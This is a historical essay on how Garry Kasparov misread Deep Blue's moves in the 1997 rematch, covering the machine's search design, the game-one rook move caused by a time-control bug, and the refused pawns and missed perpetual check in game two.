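# Kasparov's misreading of Deep Blue's moves in the 1997 rematch

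## The 1997 rematch and what experts expected of a chess computer

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a six-game match in New York to IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. It was the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a machine under tournament conditions. Kasparov drew conclusions about Deep Blue from its moves, and two of these conclusions look like mistakes in opposite directions. He and his team reportedly took a move produced by a software bug for the result of very deep calculation. This is over-attribution, which means crediting a move with more reasoning than produced it. In the next game Deep Blue passed up pawns it could have won, and Kasparov came to suspect that a person had intervened during the game to choose or change its move. If Deep Blue found the move by itself, his suspicion was under-attribution, which means denying that a machine could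 have produced a move that it did produce.

Both judgments relied on a view of how computers play chess that Kasparov shared with most grandmasters. That view described the machines of a few years earlier fairly well.

### The two matches

Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996, losing the first game, then winning three and drawing two (a win counts one point, a draw half a point). The rematch ran from May 3 to May 11, 1997, at the Equitable Center in Manhattan, for a prize fund of $1.1 million. Deep Blue won 3½–2½, though most experts had expected Kasparov to take at least four of the six points, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a match report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997). Kasparov entered the match with a rating of 2820, his highest yet, and had just scored 8½ out of 11 against elite opposition at Linares.

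| Game | Date | White | Result | Kasparov–Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 3 | Kasparov | Kasparov won, 45 moves | 1–0 |
| 2 | May 4 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won, 45 moves | 1–1 |
| 3 | May 6 | Kasparov | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | May 7 | Deep Blue | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | May 10 | Kasparov | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | May 11 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won, 19 moves | 2½–3½ |

Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves, or three minutes a move on average. A member of the IBM team sat across the board from Kasparov, typed his moves into a terminal and played the machine's replies.

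Chess notation names each square by a letter from a to h (the file, or column, counted from White's left) and a number from 1 to 8 (the rank, or row, counted from White's side). K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a pawn has no letter. So 37.Be4 means White's 37th move put a bishop on e4, and 44...Rd1, with three dots, means Black's 44th move put a rook on d1. An x marks a capture and a + marks a check. One numbered move covers a turn by each side, but programmers count in plies, and a ply is one move by one side.

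### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue searched through its legal moves, the replies to them, the answers to those replies and so on. It gave the positions at the end of the search a score, called an evaluation, then worked back to find the move that led to the best score against the best defence. Evaluations are measured in pawns or hundredths of a pawn. In this report, a positive score favours White, so +1.00 means White is better by about one pawn. The principal variation is the sequence of moves that the program currently calculates as best for both sides.

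In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the design of the machine they built. It had 30 processors, each controlling 16 special-purpose chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the others. Those processors searched a little further and passed the positions they reached to the chips, which typically searched another four or five plies and then followed captures and checks until the position was calm enough to score. During the 1997 match, the system averaged 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute. IBM's history page, also titled *Deep Blue*, gives a figure of 200 million, which is closer to the machine's speed in quiet positions. Positions with many forcing moves slowed it to about 100 million.

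Because the search was spread over so many processors, small differences in timing changed which processor did what, and the machine could behave differently when given the same position twice. Hsu told Horgan this in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview with the team three weeks after the 1996 match.

Each chip could recognise about 8,000 patterns, and it evaluated a position by adding up the values of those it found. The largest values went to material, the pieces and pawns each side has, but the chip also scored king safety, trapped pieces, pawn structure and many other features. A rook, for example, is strongest on a file with no pawns in its way, and the chip looked up its value from the pawns on the file, the enemy pieces guarding the far end, and how central the file was. If a blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might soon leave the file, the rook got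 about half the credit it would get on an open file. Campbell and colleagues say that this feature was critically important in game two. Such a feature can steer a program towards opening a file well before its search has found a way to do it.

In a three-minute search, Deep Blue covered every sequence of moves to an average depth of 12.2 plies, roughly six moves by each side, and followed some lines much further. A reply that is far better than all the alternatives is in effect forced, and a program can follow it with little computation because few branches need checking. Deep Blue gave a side credit, in steps of a quarter of a ply, each time the search met such a reply or certain kinds of threat. Once a side's credit passed two plies, the search used the excess to go deeper along that line. The builders estimated that these selective extensions reduced the depth of the search everywhere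 else by about two plies. When a smaller version of the machine was tested on two positions from the match, a nominal 12-ply search reached an estimated 30 to 40 plies in its longest lines.

Deep Blue's search horizon, the depth beyond which it did not calculate the consequences of a move, was very uneven. It might follow one forcing line to the end and miss another that began slightly too late. A program can therefore miss a perpetual check, an endless series of checks that forces a draw.

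Deep Blue searched one ply deeper at a time and used the clock to decide when to stop. Before each move it set two time targets. The normal target was roughly the time left divided by the number of moves still to play before the time control, minus a reserve. The "panic" target was about a third of all the time left. Deep Blue played its current best move at the normal target unless the search was unsettled. The important case was a fail low, in which a deeper search scored the favoured move clearly worse than expected, so the program looked for another. A drop of 15 points (0.15 of a pawn) was enough to prolong the search. The search also continued if a new move seemed about to overtake the old one. Such extensions were frequent, but only one search in the 1997 match ran all the way to the panic target.

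In an invented position that illustrates the mechanism, the program plays White and can either take a pawn with its queen or make a quiet bishop move. Black has two sensible replies to each move.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score at 2 plies | Score at 4 plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Pawn push | +1.10 | +0.30 |
| Queen takes pawn | King steps aside | +0.90 | +0.80 |
| Bishop move | Rook move | +0.50 | +0.45 |
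| Bishop move | Pawn push | +0.40 | +0.50 |

Black will choose whichever reply gives White the lower score. At two plies, the capture scores +0.90 and the bishop move +0.40, and the principal variation is "queen takes pawn, king steps aside". At four plies, the pawn push turns out to open lines against White's king, and White's best answer scores only +0.30. Black would now prefer the pawn push, so the capture's score drops by 0.60 and the capture fails low.

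If the normal time target arrives at this moment, Deep Blue keeps searching. It examines the bishop move to the same depth, scores it +0.45 and ranks it first. That score is still more than 15 points below the earlier +0.90, so Deep Blue searches White's other legal moves until it finishes that depth or reaches the panic target. If it finds nothing better, it plays the bishop move.

A spectator would see the computer pause for a long time and then decline to take a pawn. A human who did that would probably be worried about counterplay, which means active threats by the side that stands worse. The program does it because one number in its calculations has fallen below another.

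Deep Blue logged the moves, scores and times of each search. The team told Horgan that a search covered about 20 billion moves and that the machine printed only the principal line. In the example above, the log would show the capture's score falling and the bishop move that replaced it, but it would omit nearly all the positions that made the score fall.

### The picture grandmasters brought to the board

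By the 1990s strong players were studying computers' games for weaknesses, as they would any dangerous rival's. *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) lists what they found. Nobody doubted the programs' tactics, since they calculated forced sequences further than most strong players could and did not make short-range blunders. But most programs would almost always take a pawn, even if doing so wrecked their own pawn structure or exposed their king. Players called such programs materialistic.

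The other weaknesses on the list had a similar source. In closed positions, where locked pawns restrict the pieces, success depends on slow manoeuvres whose effect may be twenty plies away. In quiet positions, programs made aggressive or weakening moves when they should have waited. They could also drift into positions they handled poorly after leaving their opening book, the stored moves a program plays without calculating. Winning or losing a pawn changes a program's score immediately, but long-term damage beyond the search horizon affects it only if the programmers have written a term for that damage and given it enough weight.

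This led to anti-computer play, in which players choose positions they believe computers handle badly, even if those positions are not the best by human standards. David Levy, who had specialised in beating programs, described the method as "do nothing but do it very well". *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) gives the simple example of a player who prepares an attack behind a row of pawns, expecting the machine not to detect it until too late.

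In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an essay for *Time* magazine two weeks after the match, Kasparov wrote that he had followed the "conventional wisdom" of avoiding early clashes, playing slowly, letting the machine go wrong positionally, and making no tactical slips when the fight finally came. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, in *A new era*, written from inside his camp, say that a computer's usual style was "materialistic and tactical", with no grasp of long-term weaknesses. Outside the camp, Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, was also confident. He writes in his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* that he was not taking computers too seriously at the time and was sure that Kasparov would win both matches.

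The 1996 match supported this expectation. *25 years ago* (Schulz, 2021) recounts that Kasparov planned to use long-term ideas that the computer could not calculate and to push it out of its opening book early. The plan worked. In the last game, Deep Blue shuffled its pieces while Kasparov took space, and its pieces ended up jammed into a corner.

Kasparov had also trained for the 1996 match by playing Fritz 4, a commercial program that ran on an ordinary PC. Fritz was a plausible stand-in for Deep Blue because, according to its publisher ChessBase, it had beaten a Deep Blue prototype and won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship in Hong Kong, running on a 90 MHz Pentium. But the prototype had at most 24 chips and searched 4 to 7 million positions a second, a small fraction of the speed of the machine Kasparov played in 1997.

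Even in 1996, Deep Blue did not always play as expected. In the first game of that match it gave up a pawn with 23.d5, which Kasparov thought was a typically human move. He wrote at the time that pure calculation had led the machine to the same decision a human would have reached by human logic. So he had already seen Deep Blue give up material for something less tangible, and had explained it without supposing that a person was involved. He seems to have treated the move as an exception, which would have been easy after he won three of the next five games.

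### What had changed by May 1997

After the 1996 match in Philadelphia, the IBM team concluded that Deep Blue searched well enough but did not judge positions well enough. According to Campbell and colleagues, they spent the vast majority of the time between the matches improving its evaluation of positions. They designed a new chip with over 8,000 evaluation features, up from about 6,400, and aimed many of the additions at specific faults from the 1996 games. They also more than doubled the number of chips, from 216 to 480. The team used one software tool to find features whose weights hardly seemed to matter, then reworked several of them, including king safety and rooks on files. With another tool, they found that the machine undervalued the pawns sheltering a king, so they raised those weights.

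The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had a large part in preparing Deep Blue for the rematch. Before the 1996 match he had beaten a small version of the machine 2–0, which helped greatly to persuade the team to hire him. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he worked full-time from August 1996 on testing Deep Blue and developing its chess knowledge. His test games exposed faults, and the team wrote features to fix them. By the rematch, he had spent months looking for the same weaknesses that anti-computer play was meant to exploit.

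Benjamin was also the main author of the opening book, with help from three other grandmasters. It held only about 4,000 positions, but Deep Blue also had an "extended book", a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games that added a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had favoured. The machine therefore no longer relied entirely on its own calculation once a game left the opening book.

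Kasparov could see very little of this. The 1996 machine had played only six games under tournament conditions, all against him. A smaller version toured the country giving exhibitions and beat two American grandmasters in preparation matches, but he had no recent games by the full machine to study. He had asked for them. In *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, a 2024 interview with Peter Doggers, he said that IBM agreed, but that the contract covered only games from official competitions, and Deep Blue had played none. He called his failure to catch this "very stupid of me". He also described his opening preparation as very poor, because he had planned to play from behind his own lines, which was not his style.

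Schaeffer and Plaat are harsher, and think Kasparov refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial chess programs. They are inferring what he thought, but his choices fit that view, as does his own conclusion after the match that there should be "no special anticomputer strategy". Kasparov wanted the logs of ten Deep Blue games before any third match.

Studying one game closely might not have shown what to expect in the next, because the IBM team was allowed to change the program between games. Campbell had confirmed this in the interview with Horgan, adding that the team left the program alone in 1996 because they could not test a change properly in so short a time. According to *Rules*, IBM's online summary of the 1996 terms, the company could replace hardware or software even during play. Kasparov told Doggers that the 1997 contract was almost the same. None of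 this allowed a person to choose the machine's moves.

After the match, Kasparov wrote that IBM claimed it could alter the machine's judgment from game to game. He found this remarkable because such a change would normally need weeks of testing. His camp believed IBM had done this between the first and second games. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich inferred it from the change in Deep Blue's style, and wrote that from then on they could never be sure which Deep Blue they would face.

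## Game one: the move produced by a bug

Kasparov read too much into a single rook move, the last move Deep Blue made in game one on May 3. The machine was already losing, and the move affected only how long the game lasted. *The Independent*'s news report and Schaeffer and Plaat's match report both describe the game without mentioning the move. Kasparov's team had more reason to care about it, because he had to play the machine again the next day.

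### How Deep Blue reached a lost position

Kasparov had White and opened cautiously, as his anti-computer plan required. On move 13 he moved a knight to h4, on the edge of the board, and Deep Blue pushed its g-pawn two squares to chase it away. The knight could retreat, but the pawn's advance permanently weakened the cover around Deep Blue's king. The Independent's *Kasparov puts clear blue water between man and machine* blamed over-aggression. The chess columnist Raymond Keene (1997), in *Oblueterated*, thought a series of such pawn advances had wrecked the machine's position. He also noted that Kasparov, instead of sitting on his advantage, invited the tactical complications that computers were good at.

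Deep Blue pushed more pawns and opened up the position, and the commentators began to worry about Kasparov. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, he had everything under control. He sacrificed the exchange, letting the machine win a rook for a bishop and a pawn. *Computers and Predictions* (2017), a blog post on the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), describes this as bait, since computers were known for accepting sacrifices. In return Kasparov got two pawns side by side on the f and g files. Both were passed, meaning that no black pawn could block or capture them as they advanced.

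Kasparov and Deep Blue traded queens on moves 34 and 35. Later analysis showed that Deep Blue could still have drawn at that stage, but it missed the chance. The players then exchanged a pair of bishops and a pair of knights, and on move 44 Kasparov pushed his f-pawn to f6.

### Move 44

The moves given in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lead to this position, with Deep Blue to play as Black:

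| Side | King | Rooks | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (Kasparov) | f2 | g4 | c3 | a3, b4, c2, f6, g6 |
| Black (Deep Blue) | h6 | d5, e8 | none | a4, b5, c6, e4 |

Black has a rook against a bishop and is one pawn short, which would normally give Black a small advantage. But White's pawns on f6 and g6 are each two steps from the far end of the board, where a pawn becomes a queen. White's bishop on c3 guards the f6 pawn and the rook on g4 guards the g6 pawn, so Black's king cannot take either.

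Deep Blue played 44...Rd1. The move gave no check and did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov replied 45.g7, and the IBM team resigned for the machine.

White's threat is 46.f7. From f7 the pawn attacks the rook on e8 and also controls g8. Its advance clears the bishop's diagonal as well, so that the bishop now protects the pawn on g7. Black cannot stop both pawns:

- If Black blocks with 45...Rg8, then 46.f7 attacks that rook. If the rook takes on g7, the bishop recaptures with check and the f-pawn becomes a queen.
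- If Black plays 45...Kh7, then 46.f7 attacks the rook on e8 and prepares to make a queen on g8. The king cannot take the pawn on g7, because both the bishop and the rook protect it.

The alternative was 44...Rf5+, which checks the king along the f-file, forcing White to respond, and also attacks the pawn on f6. A natural continuation is 45.Ke3 Rxf6 46.Bxf6. Black has given up a rook for a pawn and is a bishop down, which is enough to lose. But one of the two dangerous pawns is gone, and Black still has a rook to use against the other, so White would have needed some time to win.

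So a choice between these two moves should have been easy for any chess program. Both lose, but one loses immediately.

### The fault in the time control

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, writes in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002) that the machine was going to play 44...Rf5 and prolong the game, but a bug made it play 44...Rd1 instead. The relevant passages appear in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum discussion with the programmer Robert Hyatt.

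The team had seen this bug before. Deep Blue Jr., the smaller version of the machine, played a training match against the American grandmaster Larry Christiansen before the rematch. In the first game it reached a promising position and then gave away a pawn. Hsu says that a software bug related to how the program handled time control had caused it to play a random move. By game one of the rematch, the bug had troubled the team for over a month. Joe Hoane, the team's main software engineer, worked late that night and fixed it before game two.

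Murray Campbell, another of the builders, gave a similar account to the radio producer Stephanie Foo in the 2014 programme *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He said that Deep Blue had been working on a move that would drag the game out, but switched to another at the last second. He too called the move random and blamed a bug.

The two accounts are compatible. If the time-control routine fails as it ends the search, the machine can search correctly and still play the wrong move. For example, a program might run out of time just as it begins to examine a new candidate, and play that candidate instead of the best move it had already found. Neither builder has said this happened, but this sort of fault would produce the sudden switch Campbell describes.

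The timing of the fault also helps explain why the move was so bad. In *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), an interview with Dag Spicer, Campbell said that chess programs are surprisingly robust and usually do something reasonable even with horrendous errors in the code. The search still compares the consequences of many moves, so a program with the wrong value for one evaluation feature may prefer a slightly worse move but will rarely choose one that loses immediately. That comparison can't protect against a fault that replaces the chosen move after the search has finished.

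Silver, who interviewed Campbell for his book, reports that the team had seen the bug in one earlier test game and thought they had fixed it, but had missed a case. Monty Newborn (2011) points out in *Beyond Deep Blue* that the machine had also played comparatively few games in which faults could be found, whereas commercial chess programs had thousands of users who reported them. He regards time control as one of Deep Blue's big shortcomings even when it worked as designed. Earlier versions had lost games by running out of time, so the programmers added a large safety margin, and Deep Blue played faster than it needed to.

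The team found both this bug and another, easily confused with it, in the months before the match. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), an article published a week after the match, quotes Hoane on a fault in the new chess chip that made the machine find an extra queen on the board as it searched ahead. The fault had nothing to do with move 44, and the team had a workaround for it before the match.

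### The popular version

Silver's book popularized a slightly different story, in which Deep Blue could not select a move and played a random one. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, repeats this version: the program was "unable to determine a desirable move" and "resorted to a fail-safe".

Hsu and Campbell, who built Deep Blue, both use the word "random" and blame a bug. But they also say that the program had found a reasonable move and failed to play it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it could not choose. The "fail-safe" is even more doubtful, because it suggests that someone wrote a routine to pick a random move in an emergency, and neither man mentions one in his own account. The detail may have come from Campbell, perhaps as a simplification, since Silver spoke to him. But the builders' own accounts are better evidence, and they describe an accident in the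 code that determined when to move.

In the forum discussion, Hyatt at first rejected the whole story because he took it to mean that Deep Blue had a deliberate routine for choosing random moves, and he asked who would program a chess engine to do that. Another participant replied that a bug could make the choice effectively random without anyone intending it.

### What Kasparov's team thought the move meant

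Kasparov did not know about the bug that night. The main source for how he and his team interpreted the move is Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess-software company ChessBase, who was on the team in New York as Kasparov's computer adviser. Silver retells the scene and cites an account that Friedel published on ChessBase's website in May 1997. Back at the Plaza Hotel after the game, Kasparov asked Friedel how a computer could commit suicide like that. They studied the alternative, 44...Rf5+, and found that it lost too, though Kasparov would have needed more than twenty moves to give checkmate. This suggested to them that Deep Blue might have calculated all the way to the mate and rejected the check because it also lost.

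Silver therefore did not invent the story, although his book made it famous. It was already circulating ten years before he told it. A reader called ianb104 wrote in *Behind Deep Blue*, a November 2002 review of Hsu's book, that Kasparov's team spent all night studying the move and concluded that the machine had found a very deep mate.

Hsu and Campbell were not in the hotel, though, and could only repeat what they had heard. Friedel and Kasparov could not have known what had happened inside the machine.

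| Person | Knew at first hand | Knew only from others | When the account appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedel | The team's analysis that night | The bug | May 1997, on ChessBase's website |
| Hsu | The bug and its repair | The team's analysis | 2002, in his book |
| Campbell | The bug | The team's analysis | 2012, in Silver's book; 2014, on the radio |
| Kasparov | What he himself made of the move | The bug | 2014, through his aide Mig Greengard |

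The evidence for the bug is strong, since two of Deep Blue's builders describe it and agree on the essentials. The evidence for the deep-mate theory is weaker. It rests on one witness, Friedel, whose account does not show how firmly Kasparov believed the theory. Kasparov may have considered it a serious conclusion or just the best guess available late at night. Kasparov's website says he attributed the move to "superior intelligence", but the phrase comes from Silver, so it is not separate testimony.

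Greengard told Foo that he had asked Kasparov about the bug, and that Kasparov called it ridiculous to suggest that the move had affected his later play. Kasparov's denial doesn't settle whether it did. He neither confirmed nor denied that he and Friedel analysed the move that night, or that they explained it by a distant mate.

### Was the theory reasonable?

The deep-mate theory was a fair guess for someone without the logs. Deep Blue's strength was calculation, and it had just played a move that made no sense to a human. Its builders had often been puzzled by such moves too, and had learned to presume they were good. Campbell told Spicer that the team would get upset about a move, assume it was a bug, investigate at length and discover that every other move was worse. As the programs improved, he said, a strange move was almost always a good move.

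Kasparov had also seen Deep Blue malfunction during the 1996 match, when programming errors crashed it and the team had to restart it while he waited. Those failures were obvious, but at move 44 the machine kept running and played a legal move.

Still, the theory does not by itself explain why Deep Blue rejected 44...Rf5+. If the program could calculate a mate more than twenty moves away after that check, it could also calculate the much quicker loss after 44...Rd1. A program comparing two losing moves normally chooses the one that lasts longer, so extra depth would have been a reason to give the check. The theory therefore needs a further assumption, such as that Deep Blue scored all lost positions as equally bad, but chess programs do not normally work that way.

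Deep Blue was also unlikely to have calculated a forced mate 20 moves ahead. Twenty moves by each side is 40 plies, a depth it reached at best in its longest forcing lines. It searched every line to only about 12 plies. To prove a forced mate, it would have had to find an answer to every defence, including quiet moves that its selective search was not especially likely to follow. Kasparov and Friedel did not have these figures in May 1997, because Campbell, Hoane and Hsu published them four years later.

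Hyatt's case suggests that better knowledge of computers might not have prevented the misreading. He wrote the chess program Crafty, had proofread Hsu's manuscript and had read the finished book. More than ten years later, he had forgotten the passage about the bug and called the story nonsense when it came up. According to another participant in the discussion, Hyatt had also suggested that 44...Rd1 might have been the best move Deep Blue could find, which would have meant an extremely deep search. Kasparov's team is said to have reached essentially the same explanation, though Hyatt had far more experience writing chess programs than anyone in that hotel room. He changed his mind only when someone posted the page from Hsu's book.

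## Game two: the refused pawns and the early resignation

Kasparov played Black in game two, on May 4, and resigned after White's 45th move. Arguments about the game centre on two moments. At moves 36 and 37, Deep Blue could have gone after pawns but played as a strong human worried about counterplay would. Near the end, it made a mistake that should have let Kasparov draw, but he missed the chance and resigned. Kasparov has said that he trusted the machine's last moves partly because its earlier ones had impressed him so much.

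### The closed opening

The game began as a Ruy Lopez (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5), an opening that masters have analysed for well over a century. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich write that Kasparov had decided beforehand to let Deep Blue play it. Just before the game he settled on an offbeat variation that he thought would not be in the machine's database. The variation also tends to lock the pawns together, and Schaeffer and Plaat write that Deep Blue had a reputation for playing such closed positions much worse than open ones.

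Kasparov got the position he wanted. By move 23, White's pawns on b4, c3, d5 and e4 directly faced Black's on b5, c4, d6 and e5, so none of the eight could advance. He was less successful at cutting Deep Blue off from its stored knowledge. Its opening book ran out after nine moves, but its extended book of grandmaster games covered the game until Kasparov's 19th move.

The Independent's *CHESS*, a sceptical column about the game, called the plan misguided. The columnist argued that locked pawns trouble a computer only when nothing is happening elsewhere on the board. Here White could play on the a-file, and the blocked centre made it easier for Deep Blue to concentrate there. The moves fit this argument, since Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a4 on move 19 and had both rooks behind it by move 25.

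Schaeffer and Plaat report another objection, made by one of the match commentators. Kasparov's great rival, Anatoly Karpov, favoured the variation as Black. Kasparov had spent years learning to beat it as White and had little experience of playing it as Black.

Kasparov defended by waiting, moving his bishop from f8 to e7 on move 31 and back again on move 32. In response, the Independent's columnist asked if this was really the best a human mind could do. Schaeffer and Plaat found no obvious error and attributed the defeat to a series of passive moves.

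### Move 36

After Black's 35th move the position was as follows, with Deep Blue to play as White:

| Side | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (Deep Blue) | g1 | f2 | a1, a2 | c2 | a4, b4, c3, d5, f5, g2, h3 |
| Black (Kasparov) | g8 | e8 | a8, c8 | d6 | a6, b5, c4, e5, f6, g7, h6 |

Material is level, but White's pieces are much better. Black's bishop has to stay on d6, because no black pawn can stop White's d-pawn from advancing. Black's pawn on e5 blocks the bishop's diagonal towards White's king, and Black's one active idea is to push that pawn to e4. White has pressure against the pawns on a6 and b5, with two rooks ready to use the a-file when it opens.

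Grandmasters watching the game thought they knew what would come next. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, a column for The Independent published the day after the game, gives the line they predicted:

| Move | What it does |
|---|---|
| 36.Qb6 | White's queen attacks the pawn on a6 and the bishop on d6. |
| 36...Rd8 | Black guards the bishop. |
| 37.axb5 | White wins a pawn. If Black recaptures, White exchanges all the rooks on the a-file and then takes the bishop. |
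| 37...Rab8 | Black's rook attacks the queen. |
| 38.Qxa6 | White wins a second pawn. |
| 38...e4 | Black finally gets to push the e-pawn. |

White is now two pawns up, which a materialistic program would rate highly. But the last move has opened the diagonal from Black's bishop to h2, right beside White's king. Black's queen can come to e5, where it would threaten to invade on h2 with the bishop's support and would also attack the pawns on c3, d5 and f5. The e-pawn can advance to e3. White's bishop is stuck behind that pawn, and White's queen and rooks are all on the a-file, far from the king.

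*Deep Blue's cheating move* (Albert Silver, 2015) reprints the notes that the English grandmaster John Nunn wrote on the game at the time. Nunn thought 36.Qb6 would have been wrong because Black would get "considerable counterplay" for the two pawns.

Deep Blue played 36.axb5 and Kasparov recaptured with 36...axb5. Each side lost one pawn, and the exchange opened the a-file for White's rooks. Nunn found the choice remarkable because most programs, including the commercial Fritz and Hiarcs, took the two pawns at once. He wondered whether Deep Blue had rejected them after very deep analysis or its programmers had built in something subtle.

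### Move 37

Deep Blue still had a chance to win material with 37.Qb6, which would have attacked the bishop on d6 and the pawn on b5. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich say this move would have been more in keeping with computers' tendency to go after material, and that many observers were surprised not to see it. Black also still had counterplay, because nothing yet prevented ...e4.

Deep Blue played 37.Be4, which put its bishop on the square Black's pawn needed and prevented everything Black had hoped for in the predicted line. The e-pawn could not advance, so the bishop on d6 stayed behind it and the queen could not use e5. White's bishop was also very hard to remove, because Black had no knights, no pawn that could attack it, and only a dark-squared bishop, which could not attack a light square like e4.

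Nunn called it "a cruel move" and considered Black simply lost after 37...Rxa2 38.Qxa2. Black's bishop had to stay on d6 to block the d-pawn, but Black could not keep it there and also defend b5, and White had plenty of time to bring the queen and rook in along the a-file.

Müller and Schaeffer list trapped pieces among the things that programs of the period evaluated poorly. A program might still count a bishop at close to its full value after pawns had permanently shut it in. Observers who knew of this weakness therefore saw a computer win by trapping a bishop, an advantage they expected computers to undervalue.

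People often treat the two decisions as one. At move 36 Deep Blue exchanged pawns with 36.axb5 before moving its queen. At move 37 it passed up the queen move again and blocked the e-pawn with 37.Be4. Only the second move stopped ...e4. Albert Silver's article about the "cheating move" concentrates on 36.axb5, whereas Kasparov has usually complained about 37.Be4. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich distinguish the two, treating 36.axb5 as the breakthrough and 37.Be4 as the surprise. The distinction matters because Deep Blue's logs show a separate search for each move, and a program that finds one will not necessarily find the other.

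### What people made of the two moves

Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster who commentated on the match, told *Wired* in 2001 that Deep Blue had made "an incredibly refined move" that defended while ahead and removed any hint of a countermove. He thought it had sent Kasparov "into a tizzy". Albert Silver quotes this without a move number, but the description fits 37.Be4 much better than 36.axb5.

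At the press conference after the game, Deep Blue's delighted trainer, Joel Benjamin, called it a beautiful game of "chess", as opposed to "computer chess". Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that few people would pick White as the computer if the game were used for a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by their answers alone. They added that most grandmasters would have been thrilled to play such a game as White. At the end of May, Schaeffer called the game "near flawless" (University of Alberta, 1997).

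Hartston, just as impressed, thought Deep Blue had worked out from first principles a kind of strategy that humans master only after a lifetime of playing the Ruy Lopez. Kasparov, in his essay for *Time*, credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger" and suggested that the moment could earn IBM a Nobel Prize.

The Independent's columnist was less sure there was much to explain. He thought White could have played Qb6 on either move with a big advantage, and that the main effect of the line Deep Blue chose was to demoralise Kasparov. He gave 37.Be4 an exclamation mark, the usual sign for a strong move, but put the mark in brackets.

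The sceptic has a point, because the enthusiasts mostly compared the game with 36.Qb6 followed by greedy captures, White's worst way of handling that idea. White could also have played 36.Qb6 and then Be4. The move actually played, 37.Be4, could still have been very good, but Kasparov himself wrote twenty years later that it had not been as superior as everyone believed. Even so, people were surprised that a computer chose it, and they would have been surprised even if another move had been equally good.

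### The final position

The players exchanged a pair of rooks after 37.Be4, and White's queen and remaining rook came in along the a-file, much as Nunn described. On move 43 Kasparov gave a check with his queen. He did it "almost out of spite", according to his book *Deep Thinking* (2017), from which the forum user Leto, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, copied out long passages. (The thread's title uses the name of one of Deep Blue's predecessors by mistake.)

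White's king could have gone towards the corner, but Deep Blue played 44.Kf1, towards the centre. After 44...Rb8 45.Ra6 the position was:

| Side | King | Queen | Rook | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White (Deep Blue) | f1 | c6 | a6 | e4 | b4, c3, d5, f5, g2, h3 |
| Black (Kasparov) | f7 | b6 | b8 | d6 | b5, c4, e5, f6, g7, h6 |

White's rook and queen both attack Black's queen. The obvious reply is to exchange queens with 45...Qxc6, but after 46.dxc6 White has a pawn two steps from queening, supported by a rook and a bishop. Keene (1997) reckoned in *How Kasparov lost* that Black would lose at least a piece stopping it. Hartston gave the line 46...Rc8 47.Ra7+ Rc7 48.Ra8, which leaves Black with no useful moves. Kasparov saw that the exchange was hopeless and resigned.

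Kasparov could have played 45...Qe3. This gives up the bishop, and after 46.Qxd6 White is a piece up and attacks the rook on b8. Black replies 46...Re8, which moves the rook out of danger and guards e6 and e7, where White's queen might otherwise give check. Black now threatens to take the bishop on e4 and to start checking White's king, which has very little shelter on f1.

If White saves the bishop with 47.Bf3, Black starts checking with 47...Qc1+ 48.Kf2 Qd2+ 49.Kg1 Qc1+ 50.Kh2 Qf4+. Black's queen always has another check, so the game is a draw.

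A better try is 47.h4, which gives the king an escape square on h3. The Independent's *Chess*, a column published the day after game three, reports that a computer found this idea and that further analysis then found an answer, 47...h5. The pawn on h5 guards g4, so if White's king later goes to h3, Black's queen can check it from g4 without being captured, and the perpetual check works again.

According to the same column, Black must not take the bishop first, because 47...Qxe4 loses to 48.Ra7+ followed by 49.Qd7. Keene, however, gave 47...Qxe4 as Black's best move and continued the line until Black played ...h5 on move 54 to prepare the same check on g4. He agreed with the column that Black could draw.

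### How the draw came to light

Kasparov writes in *Deep Thinking* that chess players following the match online had started analysing the game before he resigned. By the next morning they had used chess programs to show that the final position was a draw. Hyatt, who took part in the analysis, recalled in a 2009 forum discussion, *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, that several of them had spent all night on it, using every computer they had. Until then, he said, even the best player on the planet had thought the position was lost.

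Kasparov's team checked the analysis in the morning and then had to decide how to tell him. In Kasparov's account, he was walking down Fifth Avenue to lunch with his team when his coach, the grandmaster Yuri Dokhoian, told him in Russian that the final position had been a draw by perpetual check, starting with queen to e3. Kasparov stopped abruptly, with his hands on his head. Schaeffer and Plaat instead say that the team waited until he was at lunch and had drunk a glass of wine, and that he then thought for five minutes before conceding that he had missed the draw.

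Kasparov's account is similar to that of Schaeffer and Plaat, who were not there but wrote much sooner after the event. Kasparov also describes spending several minutes at lunch staring at the walls and running through the variations. He later said he had never before resigned a drawn position.

According to The Independent, C.J. Tan of IBM's Deep Blue team came on stage during game three on May 6 and announced that the team had given Deep Blue the move 45...Qe3. After several minutes, it had evaluated the position as a draw.

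### Was it really a draw?

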